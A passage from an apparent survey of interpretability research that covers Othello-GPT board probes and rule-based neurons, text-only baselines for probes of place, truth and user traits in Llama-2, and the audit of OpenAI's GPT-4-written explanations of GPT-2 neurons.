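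Some evidence suggests that the network's record of the board has shared structure. A linear probe has 192 directions, one for each of three states on 64 squares. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* replaces these with one vector per square, one per state, and a learned way of combining them. This probe also reached 99% accuracy, with 57.5% as many parameters. It was given no information about how the squares are arranged, yet about 60% of the nearest neighbours of a square's vector belonged to adjacent squares on the board. Control probes, trained on random encodings of the same boards or on boards with random colours, recovered much less of the layout. So the network's records of adjacent squares are related. The study does not claim that the network computes the board this way, and the network could still use piecemeal rules to update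 a record with shared structure.

### Decision trees for single neurons

Two of the four researchers from 2024 later worked on *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, which automated the search on the same network. The team trained a decision tree to predict each neuron's activation from the true board, the latest move and the discs that move flipped. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether E2 is "theirs", and gives a prediction at the end of each path. These trees had at most four tests per path, so the paths that predict high activation read as short rules, much like Nanda's description of the neuron on the C0 diagonal.

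In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or about 45%. Layers 5 and 6, where much of the move selection happens, had the most neurons that the trees explained this well. The team then replaced the well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees, across whole layers at a time, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Deleting the same neurons, or fixing them at their average activation, sharply reduced its accuracy.

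The team also ran a finer test of whether a neuron's effect is specific to the pattern its tree describes. For each square, they picked two patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They ablated the neurons matched to one pattern, the target, and compared positions where only the target made the move legal with positions where only the other pattern did. The table gives the results for the 48 squares outside the central four-by-four block.

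| Effect on the move | Target pattern | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its original probability | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Falls below 5% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Falls below 1% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

Large falls are four to ten times as common for the target pattern, which is good evidence that the trees pick out neurons with the right function. But in about two-thirds of cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability after every neuron matched to its pattern was removed. The team concluded that other mechanisms also predict the move. Results were weaker for the central squares, probably because the computation for them is spread across more neurons.

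These mechanisms probably don't rely on a second copy of the board. The team removed the probe's directions for each square after layer 5 and trained a new linear probe on the remaining activations. Its accuracy was 33%, no better than picking one of a square's three possible states at random. A nonlinear copy could have survived, and so could simpler information that predicts legal moves without specifying the whole board.

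The trees are informative mainly about the second step. They take the finished board as input, so a good fit shows what a neuron responds to but not how the network computed the board. A neuron that requires five conditions at once, or that matters only in combination with others, would also score badly on this test even if it followed an exact rule. The 55% of layer-5 neurons without a good tree are therefore unexplained, but they may still follow rules.

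### Other model families

These results all concern one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven families of language model (GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on the games that Li and colleagues had released, both from scratch and from versions pretrained on text. When trained on the full set of synthetic games, every model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Pretraining on text often made the results worse.

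They also had the models produce two moves in a row, which requires the second move to be legal on the board the first one creates. Error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% with the full synthetic set, and were between 22% and 37% on championship games, of which there are only about 130,000.

Yuan and Søgaard then asked whether different models arrive at similar internal representations. They learned a linear map from one model's last layer to another's and measured how closely the mapped vectors matched the second model's vectors. Average cosine similarity, where 100% means that two vectors point the same way, ranged from 69% to 97% across the pairs of models. They regard this as considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probing results.

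That seems too generous. The models they aligned had trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on synthetic games still chose an illegal move 24% to 38% of the time. Networks that make so many errors are very unlikely to have shared an accurate representation of the board. Models also prepare their predictions in the last layer, so any two that predict similar moves should look alike there, whether or not they represent the board. The study does establish that architectures other than Othello-GPT's can learn near-perfect legal play. It did not look for local rules, so it is unknown whether the other families compute the board in the same way.

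### What "world model" can mean

Yuan and Søgaard define a world model as a representation or mapping of a world, "ideally a homomorphism", which is a mapping that preserves structure. Here that would mean that each move on the board has a matching change in the representation, and that two games reaching the same position end up in the same internal state. The definition doesn't specify how the network computes the representation, so many local rules could satisfy it as well as one simple procedure.

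Whether a network meets this standard depends partly on its training games. *From States to Dynamics* describes an earlier test of two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on random games and one on championship games. The championship version sometimes predicted a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. When the testers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The version trained on random games did not have these problems.

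Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) set a more demanding standard in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, arguing that a network with a world model should use it when learning something new. They trained new networks on Othello, gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned the networks on a few examples, and looked at how they labelled other games. A network that relies on the board state should give the same label to two games that reach the same board. The trained transformer did so 70% of the time, and an untrained copy did so 71% of the time. When the boards differed, the trained network was more likely than the untrained one to give them the same label, especially if they had the same legal moves.

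In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the board. The boards it produced often had wrong squares, but their legal moves frequently matched those on the real board. They concluded that such networks often recover "enough of" the board to work out the next move. Their networks were weaker than the released one (by one of their measures, the top move was legal about 90% of the time), so the finding may not fully apply to it.

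Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a similar bias by probing another newly trained network. Linear probes were more accurate on squares that affect the next legal moves than on squares that don't, and the gap widened in deeper layers. The probes could still read the other squares, even though the network was trained only to predict the next move. Rofin and colleagues traced this to how the network learns. A square that is irrelevant now may matter three moves later, and the network can then use what it computed at earlier positions, so training reinforces recording the square early. The network also uses the same weights at every position, so if it learns to compute a square's state at positions where the square matters, it tends to do so at other positions too.

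## Probes for place, truth and user traits compared with the text alone

In a recheck of four probing studies published in October 2026, Garg compares each study's probes with predictors that use only simple features of the input. One of the studies is on Othello-GPT. The other three are on language models, and their probes predict the location of places, the truth of statements and the personal traits of users.

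### The floor and the ceiling

Garg places each probe score between two reference points. The floor is the best score a predictor can reach from a simple description of the input, such as the letter fragments in a place name. The ceiling is the best score that any predictor can reach from the full input. No probe can beat the ceiling, because the network computes its activations from that input. The share of the range that a probe recovers is

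$$U=\frac{\text{probe}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

A value of 0 means the probe does no better than the simple description, and a negative value means it does worse. For properties with a few possible values, the scores are accuracies between 0 and 1. For numbers such as latitude, they are $R^2$, the share of the variation that the predictions explain. Perfect predictions give an $R^2$ of 1, and always guessing the average gives 0.

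For example, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places around the world from the activations of Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. On the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, the probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.91. Garg found that letter fragments of the names reach 0.61 by themselves. With the ceiling at 1,

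$$U=\frac{0.91-0.61}{1-0.61}\approx 0.77,$$

so the probe recovers about three-quarters of what spelling leaves unexplained.

To estimate a floor, Garg trained a linear model, a small neural network and two kinds of boosted decision tree on the simple features, picked the one that did best on held-out training examples, and scored it once on the test set. The floor measures what these predictors can learn from the labelled examples, which is less than all the information in the text, since the letter fragments of a name nearly determine the name. A score above the floor has to come from what the language model learned in its own training or from computation on the input.

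The ceiling matters because it can change. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, a task for which the floor and ceiling have exact values. When the data became noisier, the ceiling for one statistic fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the probe recovered 78% of the range between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it, so the lower score was not evidence that the network's record of the statistic had deteriorated.

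Nobody can calculate the ceiling for place names or factual statements, because that would take a predictor with all the relevant knowledge of the world, so Garg sets it to 1. If the true ceiling is lower, the probes recover more of the range than $U$ indicates. A better text-only predictor, however, would raise the floor and lower $U$.

### The Othello board without flips

For Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. Garg built the floor from three increasingly detailed summaries of the moves, none of which accounts for flipped discs. A predictor given only the move number and a square's position reaches an accuracy of 0.62, compared with 0.46 for always guessing "empty". Adding whether the square was among the last four moves, who played there and how far it is from the latest move raises this to 0.66. Adding who played on the square at any point in the game,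 and how long ago, raises it to 0.80. This last summary describes the board as it would look if no disc were ever flipped.

Garg's linear probe on black and white labels reached 0.74, below that floor, for a recovered share of −30%. Because of the exclusive-or problem, such a probe predicts the colours only at chance, whereas a record of who played where gives the right colour for 64% of the discs. With "mine" and "theirs" labels, the floor is 0.81 and the linear probe reaches 0.99, a recovered share of 92%. The floor leaves out only the flips, so this is direct evidence that the network has computed their effects.

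The 0.80 floor comes from decision trees, which may seem an unfair comparison for a linear probe, so Garg repeated the test using only linear predictors. The floor for black and white labels dropped to 0.76, still slightly above the probe's score. Garg also gave one linear predictor both the move summary and the activations. Adding the activations changed its accuracy by −0.001 with black and white labels, but raised it by 0.18 with relative labels.

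A nonlinear probe on black and white labels reached 0.89, which is 45% of the range. This figure is probably too low. Garg trained the probes on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than Li and colleagues had used. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe was right 98.3% of the time, which would be more than 90% of the range. Both probes read the same network, so a score below the floor can't show that a network lacks the information.

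### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name through Llama-2, saved the residual stream at its last token, and trained linear probes on those activations. Besides the locations of places, they predicted when historical figures died, when songs, films and books came out, and when news headlines appeared. They concluded that language models learn linear representations of space and time, which they called basic ingredients of a world model. The table compares their $R^2$ scores for models with 7 and 70 billion parameters with Garg's floor, which uses fragments of two to four characters.

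| Dataset | Floor | Probe, 7B | Probe, 70B | Share recovered, 7B | Share recovered, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 70% | 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 63% | 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −17% | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 46% | 58% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 75% | 86% |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 21% | 54% |

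About a quarter of the world place names included a state or province. Gurnee and Tegmark changed names like "Dallas County, Iowa" to "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe would not read its activations at the state's name, but a text-only predictor can still use the state. Even so, the probes for world and US places recover well over half of the remaining range, so these claims hold up.

The New York probes do not clearly beat the spelling baseline. The smaller model's probe scores below it, and the larger model's score falls within the baseline's 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. A difference in set-up is unlikely to explain this, because Garg retrained the smaller model's probe and got 0.218, close to the published 0.219. Gurnee and Tegmark had attributed the low scores to the obscurity of the places, and took the larger model's improvement as a sign that big enough models could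 form detailed maps of cities. The improvement could equally come from better use of the borough names and numbers in the input text.

Gurnee and Tegmark's own data already suggested this. They worried that a model might store only which country a place is in, and that the probe might then put every place at the centre of its country, so they trained probes with whole countries or whole New York boroughs left out. For each place, their error measure is the share of other places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is. Random guessing scores 0.5. On the largest model, leaving out a country raised the error for its places from 0.07 to 0.16, and leaving out a borough raised it from 0.26 to 0.43, which is not far from guessing.

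A probe that predicts locations worldwide better than spelling does may still be relying on something simpler than a map. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested static word vectors on the same released places and historical figures. These vectors give each word one fixed list of numbers, learned from the words that often appear near it. The vectors for eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "centred", and those for western places to words such as "ucla" and "purdue". Many single words correlated with a place's coordinates, at up to 0.45, although none of them is itself a coordinate. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect this. If a continuous variable affects which words occur together, a linear probe can recover it from vectors learned from those co-occurrences alone.

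The world-scale result therefore shows that Llama-2 has geographical knowledge that the spelling of the names does not supply. It does not show that the model arranges this knowledge as a map or uses it. There is some evidence that the model uses its knowledge of dates. When Gurnee and Tegmark fixed a single neuron at different values, the 7-billion-parameter model changed the release decade it predicted for a song, a film and a book.

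### True and false statements

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes on Llama-2 to separate true statements from false ones. They built most of their statements from templates, with one set about which country a city is in and another about what a Spanish word means in English. They claimed that large enough models represent truth along a linear direction, and that a probe trained on one set also works on sets with other topics and wording.

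Garg's text-only baseline uses fragments of words and letters from each statement. It scores near the chance level of 0.5 on most sets (0.46 on cities), but reaches 0.99 on statements that one number is larger than another and 0.97 on statements that one is smaller. Marks and Tegmark wrote these statements with spelled-out numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine. In the "larger" set, a statement containing "than fifty" is usually true and one containing "than ninety" is usually false, so a classifier can learn the answers from a few number words. A high score from a probe trained and tested on one of these sets is therefore little evidence that it detects more than these word patterns.

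Learning the wording of number comparisons did not help a text classifier judge the Spanish translations. Trained on both number sets, the classifier scored 0.49 on the translations, while the probes on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models both scored 0.97. In a second test, Garg trained the classifier on statements about cities and their negations, then tested it on negated translations. It scored 0.50, while the probes scored 0.96 and 0.99.

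When two sets share almost no wording, a text classifier will almost always score at chance. The comparison therefore rules out wording as an explanation for the probes' scores, but not other properties, such as how probable a sentence is. Marks and Tegmark report that in the plain translations, truth correlates at 0.95 with the probability the largest model assigns to a statement, so a probe that tracked probability could also do well. In the negated translations the correlation is −0.89, so such a probe would do badly. Scores on the negated translations are therefore better evidence that the probes detect something close to truth.

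Probes do not always transfer from one type of statement to its opposite. A classifier trained only on "larger than" gets every "smaller than" statement wrong, because the same cues now point to the opposite answer. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model scored only 0.07, and the one on the largest model scored 0.55. Probes trained on cities alone scored 0.75 and 0.37, respectively, on the negated versions. Marks and Tegmark had seen that small models often separate true from false along conflicting directions for a statement type and its opposite, and they found that training on both improves transfer. The evidence best supports their claim for probes trained on both types in the larger models.

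They also had evidence from intervening on the model, which a text-only baseline cannot test. Shifting the 13-billion-parameter model's activations along the best probe direction moved its true-or-false output on false translations 85% of the way to its output on true ones. But a direction learned from probable and improbable text moved it 70% of the way, so the intervention does not cleanly separate truth from probability.

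### User traits

The fourth recheck concerned a 2024 study by Yida Chen and colleagues, who trained linear probes on a chat version of Llama-2 to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They presented the results as evidence that the chatbot builds an internal model of its user. Their reading probes use activations recorded after a prompt that asks the model about the user. Their control probes, which are meant for steering the chatbot, use activations from the end of the user's message. Garg compared the accuracy of both types of probe with a classifier trained on word and letter fragments.

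| Trait | Text classifier | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe scores within the classifier's 95% confidence interval, and every control probe scores below the classifier. The recovered share means little when the floor is this high. For example, the control probe for education scores only about four points below the classifier, but its $U$ is −117%. Garg therefore relies on the raw scores.

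The scores are so close because GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote the conversations while playing users with a given trait, so the trait shows in the text by design. The classifier did about as well with the user's messages alone. When Garg trained it on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, depending on the trait, so it had partly learned GPT-3.5's writing style. The probes might lose less accuracy on this test, but Garg lists no probe scores for it.

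The published accuracies therefore can't show whether the chatbot has a model of its user. A chatbot that did infer a user's age would also have to rely on cues in the text. An undated blog post, *what gives you away how llms form opinions of you*, tries to isolate such cues by changing one feature of a message at a time and measuring how probes on a small Llama model respond. One emoji changed the gender estimate more than any other edit. This identifies a cue, but the estimate would change whether the model had inferred the user's gender or only encoded the emoji.

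### How far the verdicts depend on the floor

The linear probe on black and white labels recovers 33% of the range between floor and ceiling when the floor is Garg's least detailed summary of the Othello moves, and −30% when it is the most detailed. A summary that also guessed at flips would raise the floor further, and one that applied all the rules would reach the ceiling, leaving no range to measure. Garg recommends choosing a floor that fits the scientific question before looking at the probe scores, and reporting several floors when no single one is clearly right. The Othello recheck has three floors, but the rechecks for places, truth and user traits base theirs only on fragments of text.

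Other researchers have begun to include such comparisons in new probing studies. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a text classifier and always guessing the most common label. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a text classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the sycophancy probes on one model and within 0.03 to 0.08 on another, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. By contrast, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that a word-based classifier trained on synthetic conversations did significantly worse than the probe on separate evaluation sets. As with the truth probes, the probe's advantage over the text classifier appeared when the test data differed from the training data.

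Requiring a probe to outperform a text-only classifier is a reasonable standard of evidence, but it can miss information that a model has. A network may discard some of the wording while computing something that a text classifier cannot. Its probe could then score below the text classifier and still provide predictive information that the text features lack. Training one predictor on the text features and the activations together would reveal this. Garg did so for Othello-GPT but not for the language models.

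As of early December 2026, none of the original teams appears to have published a reply. The New York result would be among the easiest to examine further because Gurnee and Tegmark released their data and code. Anyone could add Llama-2's activations to the spelling features and measure whether the predicted locations improve.

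## OpenAI's automated explanations of GPT-2 neurons

Researchers could check the Othello probes against the actual board, but most neurons in a language model have no known correct description. Anyone who describes a neuron in words therefore also needs a way to test the description.

GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 307,200 neurons, too many for people to study one by one. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write a short explanation of each neuron and score it. OpenAI released the explanations and scores in May 2023. That September, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) audited some of the explanations with the highest scores. It found that they were often wrong about which text makes a neuron fire and were little help in finding neurons that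 affect the model's output.

### How GPT-4 wrote and scored the explanations

Bills and colleagues first ran text through GPT-2 XL and recorded each neuron's activation on every token. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), who later modified the released code, report in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* that the sample was 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from the model's training data. For each neuron, Bills and colleagues picked the five excerpts with the highest activations and gave them to GPT-4 as a list of tokens, each with its activation. GPT-4 then wrote a short explanation, such as "years, specifically four-digit years".

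To score the explanation, OpenAI used GPT-4 again, giving it the explanation and new excerpts without the activations. GPT-4, now acting as the simulator, predicts the neuron's activation on each token. It assigns probabilities to values on a scale from 0 to 10, and the prediction is the average of those values weighted by their probabilities. If the simulator gives a 10% chance to 0, 70% to 1 and 20% to 2, the prediction is 1.1.

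The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations $a_i$ and the predictions $s_i$:

$$\rho=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

Here $i$ runs over tokens, and $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are the averages. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. The simulator's arbitrary scale doesn't affect the score, because correlation ignores units. The released scoring file, *neuron-explainer/neuron_explainer/explanations/explanations.py*, pools the tokens from all of a neuron's excerpts and computes one correlation, instead of averaging a separate correlation for each excerpt. The score therefore depends on how well the simulator predicts which excerpts the neuron responds to, as well as which words within them.

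A high correlation shows that the explanation predicts when the neuron fires, but not that it captures what the neuron does to the output. Bills and colleagues had a second measure for this, the ablation score, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university seminar notes, write as

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[D\big(m(x,\,n=s(x)),\,m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[D\big(m(x,\,n=\mu),\,m(x)\big)\big]}$$

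Here $m(x)$ is the model's next-token probabilities on text $x$. The numerator measures how far these shift when the simulator's predictions $s(x)$ replace the activations of neuron $n$. The denominator measures the shift when the neuron's average activation $\mu$ replaces them instead. $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two sets of probabilities are, averaged over tokens. A score of 1 means that replacing the activations with the predictions doesn't change the output, and 0 means that the predictions do no better than the constant $\mu$.

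The ablation score takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy. They also worried that GPT-4 might write explanations that work for another copy of GPT-4 but make no sense to people, so they checked that human raters preferred the explanations with higher scores.

### Scores on selected and random text

The score depends heavily on which excerpts the simulator is tested on. On random text, scores were low and got lower in deeper layers. Most neurons fire rarely, so a small random sample may contain hardly any activity to predict. Many also respond to several unrelated things, so no short explanation will cover them all.

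Bills and colleagues therefore also reported a "top-and-random" score, computed on both random excerpts and excerpts that strongly activate the neuron. These scores were higher. Huang and colleagues say the score attached to each explanation is of this kind, computed on five excerpts with top activations and five chosen at random.

Even with this help, few explanations scored well. OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons with explanations that scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues count about 1,700, roughly 0.6% of the total. In layer 10, which Bills and colleagues used for comparisons, the average score was 0.147. OpenAI said in its announcement that "the vast majority of our explanations score poorly" and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. It also reported that human explanations were better than GPT-4's.

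Lee and colleagues got similar averages when they repeated the process on smaller samples with a cheaper simulator, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct. With OpenAI's prompt and GPT-4 writing the explanations, neurons drawn at random from every layer averaged 0.12. Neurons that had originally scored above 0.35 averaged only 0.23 this time. The drop probably comes partly from the weaker simulator and partly from selection, since choosing neurons for their high scores also picks out some whose scores on the original ten excerpts were high by chance.

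### The release and a bug in the activations

OpenAI released the explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons, code for explaining and scoring neurons with its public models, and a website for browsing the results. The data include the excerpts on which each neuron was most active, samples from lower ranges of activation, and a random sample. With the code and data, an outsider could write a competing explanation and score it the same way.

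OpenAI later found a bug in its version of GELU, the activation function that GPT-2's neurons use. According to SourcePulse's *automated-interpretability by openai*, a summary of the code repository, the bug made the neurons' activations differ from those of the original implementation. SourcePulse calls the discrepancies minor and gives no figures. Small errors should barely affect a correlation, which depends mostly on the largest activations, but they could change whether a value close to zero counts as firing. Anyone who recomputes the activations with the original GELU should therefore expect a few mismatches with the released data.

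### Whether neurons fire on what the explanations name

Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 neurons from those with a score of at least 0.8. They took each explanation to mean that the neuron fires on every string that fits the explanation and on no others, and they counted any activation above zero as firing.

This reading can fail in two ways, and they built a set of sentences to test for each. To find strings that the explanation covers but that do not activate the neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each one in a sentence. To find strings that activate the neuron but that the explanation does not cover, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated it and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the explanation covered them. They checked the results by hand, found more than 95% of the sentences valid, and left out the wrong and ambiguous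 ones. For explanations about spelling, which GPT-3.5 handles poorly, they used a short program instead.

Across the 300 neurons, a neuron fired on an average of 64% of the strings its explanation named (a precision of 0.64), and the explanation named an average of 50% of the strings on which the neuron fired (a recall of 0.50), for an F1 of 0.56. (The Othello work on move patterns used the two terms the other way round, because there the neuron was predicting the pattern.) Explanations randomly paired with the wrong neurons scored 0.00, so the real ones carry a good deal of information despite these errors.

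Many of the errors are odd. A neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. One explained as four-digit years fired on "1959" but not on "2003", and also fired in a sentence about revamping a website. Another, explained as reflexive pronouns, fired on "themselves" but not on "herself".

OpenAI claimed only that high-scoring explanations account for a neuron's strongest activations, so the precision errors damage its claim more than the missed activations do. Some of the missed activations may be weak, and an explanation written from five top excerpts could hardly be expected to cover those. Weak firing doesn't account for the precision errors, because the audit counted even a tiny positive activation as a success and 36% of the named strings still failed to produce one.

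Within this group, an explanation's F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with its simulation score, so an explanation that scored 0.95 was no more likely to be accurate than one that scored 0.82. All 300 neurons came from the top 0.6% and their scores covered a narrow range, so this result doesn't show that the score is useless across the whole network.

Huang and colleagues also tested groups of neurons, in case a concept is spread over several of them. For each explanation, they selected the neurons whose explanations were closest in meaning to it, trained a linear probe to detect the concept from those neurons' activations, and compared it with a probe trained on the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

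| Neurons given to the probe | F1, neurons with similar explanations | F1, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The probes improve with more neurons, but the advantage of using the explanations to choose those neurons shrinks from 0.31 to 0.04. Sixteen random neurons are almost as informative about a concept as sixteen that GPT-4's explanations associate with it. Information about these concepts seems to be spread widely through a layer, and a concept's presence in a neuron's activations is weak evidence that the neuron's function is to represent it.

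### How a poor explanation can get a high score

It may seem strange that a neuron can have a correlation above 0.8 and an F1 near 0.5. Suppose that GPT-4 has explained a neuron as "years", and that a tester tries 100 strings, 10 of which are years. The neuron fires on 4 of the years and 4 of the other 90 strings. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{4}{10}=0.4,\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{4}{8}=0.5,\qquad F_1=\frac{2\times0.4\times0.5}{0.4+0.5}\approx0.44.$$

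To compare this with a correlation, treat every activation and every prediction as either 0 or 1. If there are $N$ items, the neuron fires on $A$ of them, the explanation predicts firing on $B$, and both happen on $T$, the Pearson formula becomes

$$\rho=\frac{NT-AB}{\sqrt{A(N-A)\,B(N-B)}}.$$

On the tester's 100 strings, $A=8$, $B=10$ and $T=4$, so the correlation is about 0.39. The explanation looks poor on this measure too, so the choice between F1 and correlation doesn't explain why the audit's results differ from OpenAI's scores.

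The correlation depends on the choice of text. Suppose the neuron responds most strongly to its four years, so each of the five top excerpts contains one of them, once. The five random excerpts probably contain no years and none of the four other strings. In that case, the neuron fires on five of the 640 tokens in the ten excerpts, the explanation predicts firing on the same five, and the correlation is exactly 1.

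The six years that don't activate the neuron can lower the score only if they appear in the random excerpts. If 1% of excerpts contain one, the chance that at least one of the five does is $1-0.99^5$, or about 5%. Even then the penalty is small. The correlation is 0.91 with one such year in the sample ($N=640$, $A=5$, $B=6$ and $T=5$) and 0.84 with two. Huang and colleagues make the same argument about a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has an explanation naming both 2000 and 2001.

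The audit's sampling is also biased, because it gives every string on GPT-3.5's list equal weight, however rare the string is in real text. If an explanation is right about common years and wrong about rare ones, its F1 score would understate how well it predicts the neuron's behaviour on ordinary text. Equal weighting is better for someone who wants to know whether the neuron represents years in general, or who plans to use the explanation on unusual inputs.

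### Swapping activations

The intervention test asked whether a neuron passes on the concept in its explanation to the rest of the model. Huang and colleagues illustrate it with the prompt "The year after 2023 is", which the model should complete with 2024. They patch in the neuron's activation from a second prompt, "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. In symbols, the test is whether

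$$\tau\big(M_{a\leftarrow z}(b)\big)=\tau\big(M(s)\big)$$

where $b$ is the prompt under test, $s$ is the second prompt, $z$ is the value of neuron $a$ on $s$, and $\tau$ reads the answer from the model's output. The score is the percentage of prompt pairs for which the two sides match. A fair test needs a task that the model already performs perfectly, since otherwise a failure might reflect the model's own mistakes.

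The tasks covered four concepts that appear in about 80,000 of the released explanations.

| Concept | Share of all explanations | Task | Example with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | Unit conversion | The hiking trail stretches for 2 miles (3.2 |
| Numbers | 13% | Comparison | A sentence that dates a war to 1935 and a man's birth to 1937 ends with "after" |
| Verbs | 9% | Verb tense | They play piano every day, so I believe yesterday they also played piano |
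| Time expressions | 0.3% | Verb tense | The same sentence, with the swap at the time expression |
| Locations | 4% | Capitals | The capital of Canada is Ottawa |

Huang and colleagues swapped groups of neurons as well as single ones. For each concept, they ranked a layer's neurons by how confidently GPT-4's explanations linked them to it, then swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on up to the whole layer. For comparison, they also swapped randomly chosen neurons, and neurons chosen for being active on the concept's words and inactive on the other words in the test prompts.

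The groups of neurons that GPT-4's explanations picked out did about as well as random groups of the same size. The exception was numbers, where the explanations beat random choice but did far worse than selection by activation. Swapping the 20% of first-layer neurons whose activations best matched the concept produced 80% of the effect of swapping all of them. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as its explanation implied.

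Selecting neurons by activation had an advantage because it used the test prompts, whereas GPT-4 had written its explanations months earlier from other text. The large lead of activation-based selection therefore overstates how badly the explanations did. The comparison with random choice doesn't have this problem, and by that comparison, someone who wanted to edit what the model does with verbs or locations would have gained almost nothing by consulting the explanations.

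### What the audit changed

OpenAI had already called the dataset imperfect and warned that even high-scoring explanations might do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they describe a correlation. In their contributions statement, Bills and colleagues credit one of their group, Leo Gao, with first noticing that the explanations were too broad, which is the cause of the low precision. Huang and colleagues thank two of the OpenAI researchers for discussing the evaluation with them.

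The audit therefore narrows the claim about the 0.8 group. The explanations can still account for most of those neurons' strongest activations, but they don't define what the neurons respond to, although a person browsing the website would naturally read a label like "days of the week" that way. OpenAI gave a general warning, and the audit quantified the problem for the explanations that seemed most trustworthy.

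OpenAI had claimed even less about causal effects. It explained in its announcement that the method describes when a neuron fires "without saying anything about its downstream effects". For instance, a neuron that fires on full stops might lead later layers to predict a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. The swapping test shows that the released explanations don't provide information about these effects, but it doesn't contradict anything OpenAI had said.

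The failures with single neurons are weak evidence against the explanations. If dozens of neurons encode the same year, changing one leaves the others in place, and the model still answers 2024 even if the explanation is accurate. This redundancy does not account for the group results, where the explanations of many neurons together were a poor guide to which ones mattered, while their activations were a good one.

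OpenAI had itself raised the possibility that neurons are too complex to describe briefly, so Bills and colleagues searched for directions, each a weighted combination of neurons, that would be easier to explain. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the weights so that its activations better matched the simulator's predictions, and repeated. In layer 10, the directions reached an average top-and-random score of 0.718, against 0.147 for single neurons. This supports the view that neurons are a poor unit to explain, but some of the increase is expected because the procedure adjusted the directions to raise their scores, and the top-and-random score doesn't detect when an explanation is too broad.

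Huang and colleagues also objected to writing the explanations in ordinary language, because it can be ambiguous. For example, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not include question marks. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", and "mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover pizza toppings, all Italian food or both. Vaguer explanations are harder to refute, and a tester has to decide what an explanation means before counting its errors. Huang and colleagues suggested that a programming language might be a better medium. The ambiguity also affects their own figures, because GPT-3.5 interpreted each explanation and they could remove only the ambiguous cases they noticed.

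### Checks on the metrics

A metric for scoring explanations should give a lower score when someone deliberately makes an explanation worse. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) turned this requirement into two tests and applied them to 18 metrics that researchers had used or could have used, on neurons from vision and language models.

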